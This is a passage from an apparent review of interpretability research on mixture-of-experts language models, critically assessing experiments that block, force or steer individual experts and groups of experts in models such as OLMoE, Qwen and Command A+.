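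To show that the method could detect an effect, Engmann and colleagues repeated it with each expert's routing weight on the particular token. They found an effect of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer. But one of the 60 failed tests, for variation in activation in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, had a similar effect of 0.222. In the rank-based test, the p-values were 0.019 and 0.036, and neither would pass its corrected threshold. So the contrast between success and failure is less clear than the researchers suggest.

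The comparison also doesn't account for how often each expert runs, because the design removes experts only on tokens where they are running. Suppose removing either of two experts raises the loss by 0.01 on each token where it runs, but the first runs on 20% of tokens and the second on 2%. Deleting the first from the model would raise the total loss ten times as much as deleting the second. Usage could therefore still be a sensible guide to which experts to delete, even if it doesn't predict the harm on a particular token.

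### Why a missing expert may not matter

Suppose experts 17 and 5 both make the word "plaintiff" likely, and either is enough. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both makes the word unlikely. Testing the experts one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

Engmann and colleagues looked for this kind of redundancy in OLMoE, which runs eight experts on each token. They removed the expert with the highest weight, then the top two, and so on up to seven. In the early and middle layers tested, removing seven raised the average loss by at most 0.083, which corresponds to making the right token about 8% less likely. In the last layer, removing the top expert alone raised it by 0.082, and removing seven raised it by 0.431.

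Even in the last layer, the harm was concentrated at relatively few positions. With seven experts removed, the median increase was below 0.02, but at the worst 5% of positions the right token became at least 14 times less likely. An average over all tokens can therefore hide the few cases where the experts are essential. If expert 17 matters mainly for unusual legal terms, a test on ordinary text would probably miss its importance.

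These results could mean that the remaining expert supplies the same information as the missing ones, that later layers make up for the loss, or that the experts in that layer add little for most tokens, since the hidden state also passes around them unchanged. Removing all eight experts would help separate these explanations. If that also did little harm, the eighth expert could not have been filling in for the others.

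Some evidence suggests that an expert's changes to the hidden state fade before they reach the output. In OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with higher routing weights changed the hidden state more at every layer tested. But in OLMoE, the last layer was the only one where larger changes to the hidden state clearly corresponded to larger effects on the output. An expert can therefore change the hidden state substantially without changing the prediction.

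### Experts that can add only one thing

Ternovtsii and Bilak found much larger effects from single experts, using a model designed to make them easy to interpret. It has at most 84 million parameters, with 1,024 very small experts in each of eight layers. These are called rank-1 experts because each computes

E(x) = u · σ(v · x)

where u and v are fixed vectors and σ is a smooth nonlinear function. The expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and adds a multiple of one other vector. A researcher can list the words that this vector makes more likely and use the list as a label.

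The researchers' claim that these experts are monosemantic by construction is too strong, because one direction can respond to several unrelated concepts, as a single neuron can. From the word lists, the researchers judged only about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic.

The table compares blocking one expert for a category with steering the router towards an expert for that category. The figures are changes in the probability of the category's words on related prompts.

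| Category | Blocking one expert | Steering towards an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time words | −33.7% | +191% |
| Places | −23.2% | +41% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | +63% |
| Discourse connectives ("moreover") | −0.4% | +7% |

Blocking the number expert did nothing because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts. Steering could still make number words more likely, so an expert can produce an effect without being needed for it on a given set of prompts. Steering is less exact than blocking because it shifts every routing score in the layer and can bring in other experts.

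As a control, Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked random experts and found no effect. The comparison is unfair because the model runs only 12 of its 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert has about a 1% chance of running on a given token. Blocking an expert that would not have run changes nothing. The random experts had no effect for the same reason as the number expert, so the control doesn't show that the time expert is special.

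Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a matched control. It disabled the expert with the highest weight on each prompt, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average change was largest in the first layer (0.232) and the seventh (0.162). Blocking the time expert gave 0.139, and blocking the place expert gave 0.512. The time expert's overall effect is not unusual for an expert with a high weight, so the evidence for its label has to come from which words became less likely. A better control would block other experts that run on the same prompts with similar weights and measure how the probabilities of time words change.

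They also rewrote the place expert's output vector while leaving the router alone. The probability of place words fell by 45.8%, and control prompts did not change. This isolates the effect of the expert's content, because the expert still runs wherever it did before. The fall was about twice as large as when they blocked a place expert, possibly because a substitute takes over when the router can't select the usual expert. If so, the substitute doesn't seem to be one of the expert's close neighbours, at least for time words. Blocking the time expert together with 99 of its neighbours lowered the probability of time words by 33.4%, almost exactly as much as blocking it alone.

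### Perfect labels and forced operations

When a task has exact answers, researchers can check whether a forced expert does what its label implies. In *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained small four-layer models to apply one of four operations, modulo 31, to a number from 0 to 30: add 1, add 7, double, or triple and then add 5. Each layer selects one of four experts, which all layers share. In one version, training rewarded the routers for selecting the expert assigned to the requested operation, and they learned to do so perfectly.

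The researchers then left the request unchanged but forced the model to use a randomly chosen operation's expert in all four layers. If the request is to add 1 to 5 and the doubling expert is forced, the answer should be 10 instead of 6. If forcing the expert had no effect, the model would still give the forced operation's answer 27% of the time, because the forced operation is the requested one a quarter of the time and different operations sometimes agree, as when adding 1 and doubling both turn 1 into 2.

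The table gives averages over three training runs. The error column shows the error in the model's final answer after eight operations in a row, without forcing.

| Training sequences | Routes matching labels | Error without forcing | Intended result when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 96.4% | 37% |
| 256 | 100% | 0.1% | 81% |
| 16,384 | 100% | 0.0% | 95% |

A perfect match between routes and labels does not guarantee that forcing will work. The models trained on 256 sequences almost always answered correctly and their routes matched the labels perfectly, yet forcing failed about one time in five. The 37% in the top row is less clear evidence, because the models trained on only 64 sequences had not learned the task. Their final answers were about as accurate as guesses, and an expert can hardly carry out an operation that the whole model has not learned.

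Wang and colleagues also prove that the gap can be as wide as possible. A model could have a shared part that computes the right answer, experts that all add zero, and a router that selects the expert whose label matches the request. Its answers and route labels would all be correct, but forcing a different expert would not change its output. No amount of ordinary use would distinguish it from a model whose experts compute the answers.

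The result also depends on how many layers the researcher forces. In the models trained on 16,384 sequences, forcing all four layers gave the intended answer about 95% of the time. Forcing one layer gave it only 27% to 29% of the time, which is close to the rate for a model whose answer doesn't depend on the forced expert. The evidence therefore supports the name "doubling" for the four-layer path, but not for one expert in one layer.

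Even the name "doubling" may overstate what the path does. In another version, the researchers trained the models directly on forced choices but withheld 16 of the 124 combinations of number and operation, including doubling 7. Forcing then worked every time on the combinations seen in training but only 0.2% of the time on those withheld, so the path had learned the individual cases and did not extend the operation to new ones.

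Another experiment replaced one selected expert at a time, keeping its weight fixed, in models trained without route labels. When each layer had its own experts, a random replacement raised the final error rate by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the replacement whose output differed most from the original raised it by 15 to 19 points. When all layers shared one set of experts, the increases were only 2 to 4 points for a random replacement and 3 to 6 points for the most different one. The choice of expert therefore affects accuracy, but using the wrong expert at any one place usually leaves the final answer correct.

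### One expert or sixteen

Removing a group of experts leaves fewer substitutes. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) blocked groups of 16 experts in Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model that runs 8 of 128 experts on each token. They chose groups that the router favoured for one language or type of task, and recorded their predictions before blocking anything. They counted a group as selective if blocking it harmed its own category more than blocking 16 random experts did, and harmed every other category at most a third as much.

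The table shows the rise in loss per token. The random column is an upper limit, two standard deviations above the average for random groups.

| Group blocked | Own category | Random groups | Worst effect on another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
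| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not reported |

All the groups except "general" did more harm than random groups, but only Arabic clearly passed both tests once the researchers allowed for uncertainty. Spanish met the limit of a third by 0.002 but missed it by 0.015 when the researchers repeated the test at higher numerical precision. Counting selective groups therefore exaggerates the difference between Spanish and code, which missed the limit by only 0.009.

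The random groups match the chosen ones in size but not in how often they run on the text. The 16 experts chosen for their use on Arabic text will run there more often than 16 random experts, so blocking them removes more computation. Salomone and colleagues also appear to block the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, although expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next. A group chosen separately for each layer might be more selective.

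Zhou and colleagues studied neurons, a finer unit, and found that the models they studied rely on the neurons with the highest importance scores for a subject. Keeping only the 75% of neurons that scored highest across subjects preserved, on average, 91% to 98% of performance in six models. This is consistent with the finding by Engmann and colleagues that usage statistics failed to predict harm on single tokens, because total importance over a whole body of text also reflects how often a neuron is active.

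### Differences between models, layers and outcomes

The strongest forcing results come from Qwen3-30B-A3B, whereas the 60 tests of usage statistics come from three other models. Athmaram and colleagues also tried forcing the religion path in those three. Religion words were 3.2 times as likely as with a random path in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, against 7.1 times in Qwen3. Forcing single experts may have little effect in models where they are easy to identify from usage statistics, but nobody has run both tests in full on the same model.

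Some of the difference comes from how each model applies routing weights. OLMoE does not rescale the selected experts' weights to add up to one, so the same bonus raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98 and made the layer's output unusually large. Forcing the clock-time path with this bonus did not increase the share of digits. With the total held at its normal level, forcing the path raised the share from 4% to 28%, although only 4 of 40 continuations began with a valid time.

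Two results about language seem to conflict, but the choice of layers may explain the difference. Athmaram and colleagues could not steer Qwen3-30B-A3B towards a language by forcing experts in the middle layers, where forcing works best for digits and religion. In the late layers of the same model, Chen and colleagues blocked experts that mainly served one language, and the model often stopped writing in that language. Blocking the experts of other languages had little effect. This control used the same kind of specialist from the same layers, but did not match how often the experts run, since another language's experts seldom run on the text being tested.

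The same intervention can also look harmless or severe depending on what the researcher measures. Chen and colleagues found that the model could lose control of its output language and still solve the mathematics problems. It failed to keep to the right language even when asked only to repeat a text. When Salomone and colleagues blocked the mathematics group in Command A+, accuracy fell on both mathematics and general reasoning questions, but the effect looked selective when they measured the probability of the correct solution. Blocking the code group made the model much worse at predicting the text of programming problems, yet it solved just as many of the 60 problems as before. With so few problems, the test could have missed a drop of several percentage points.
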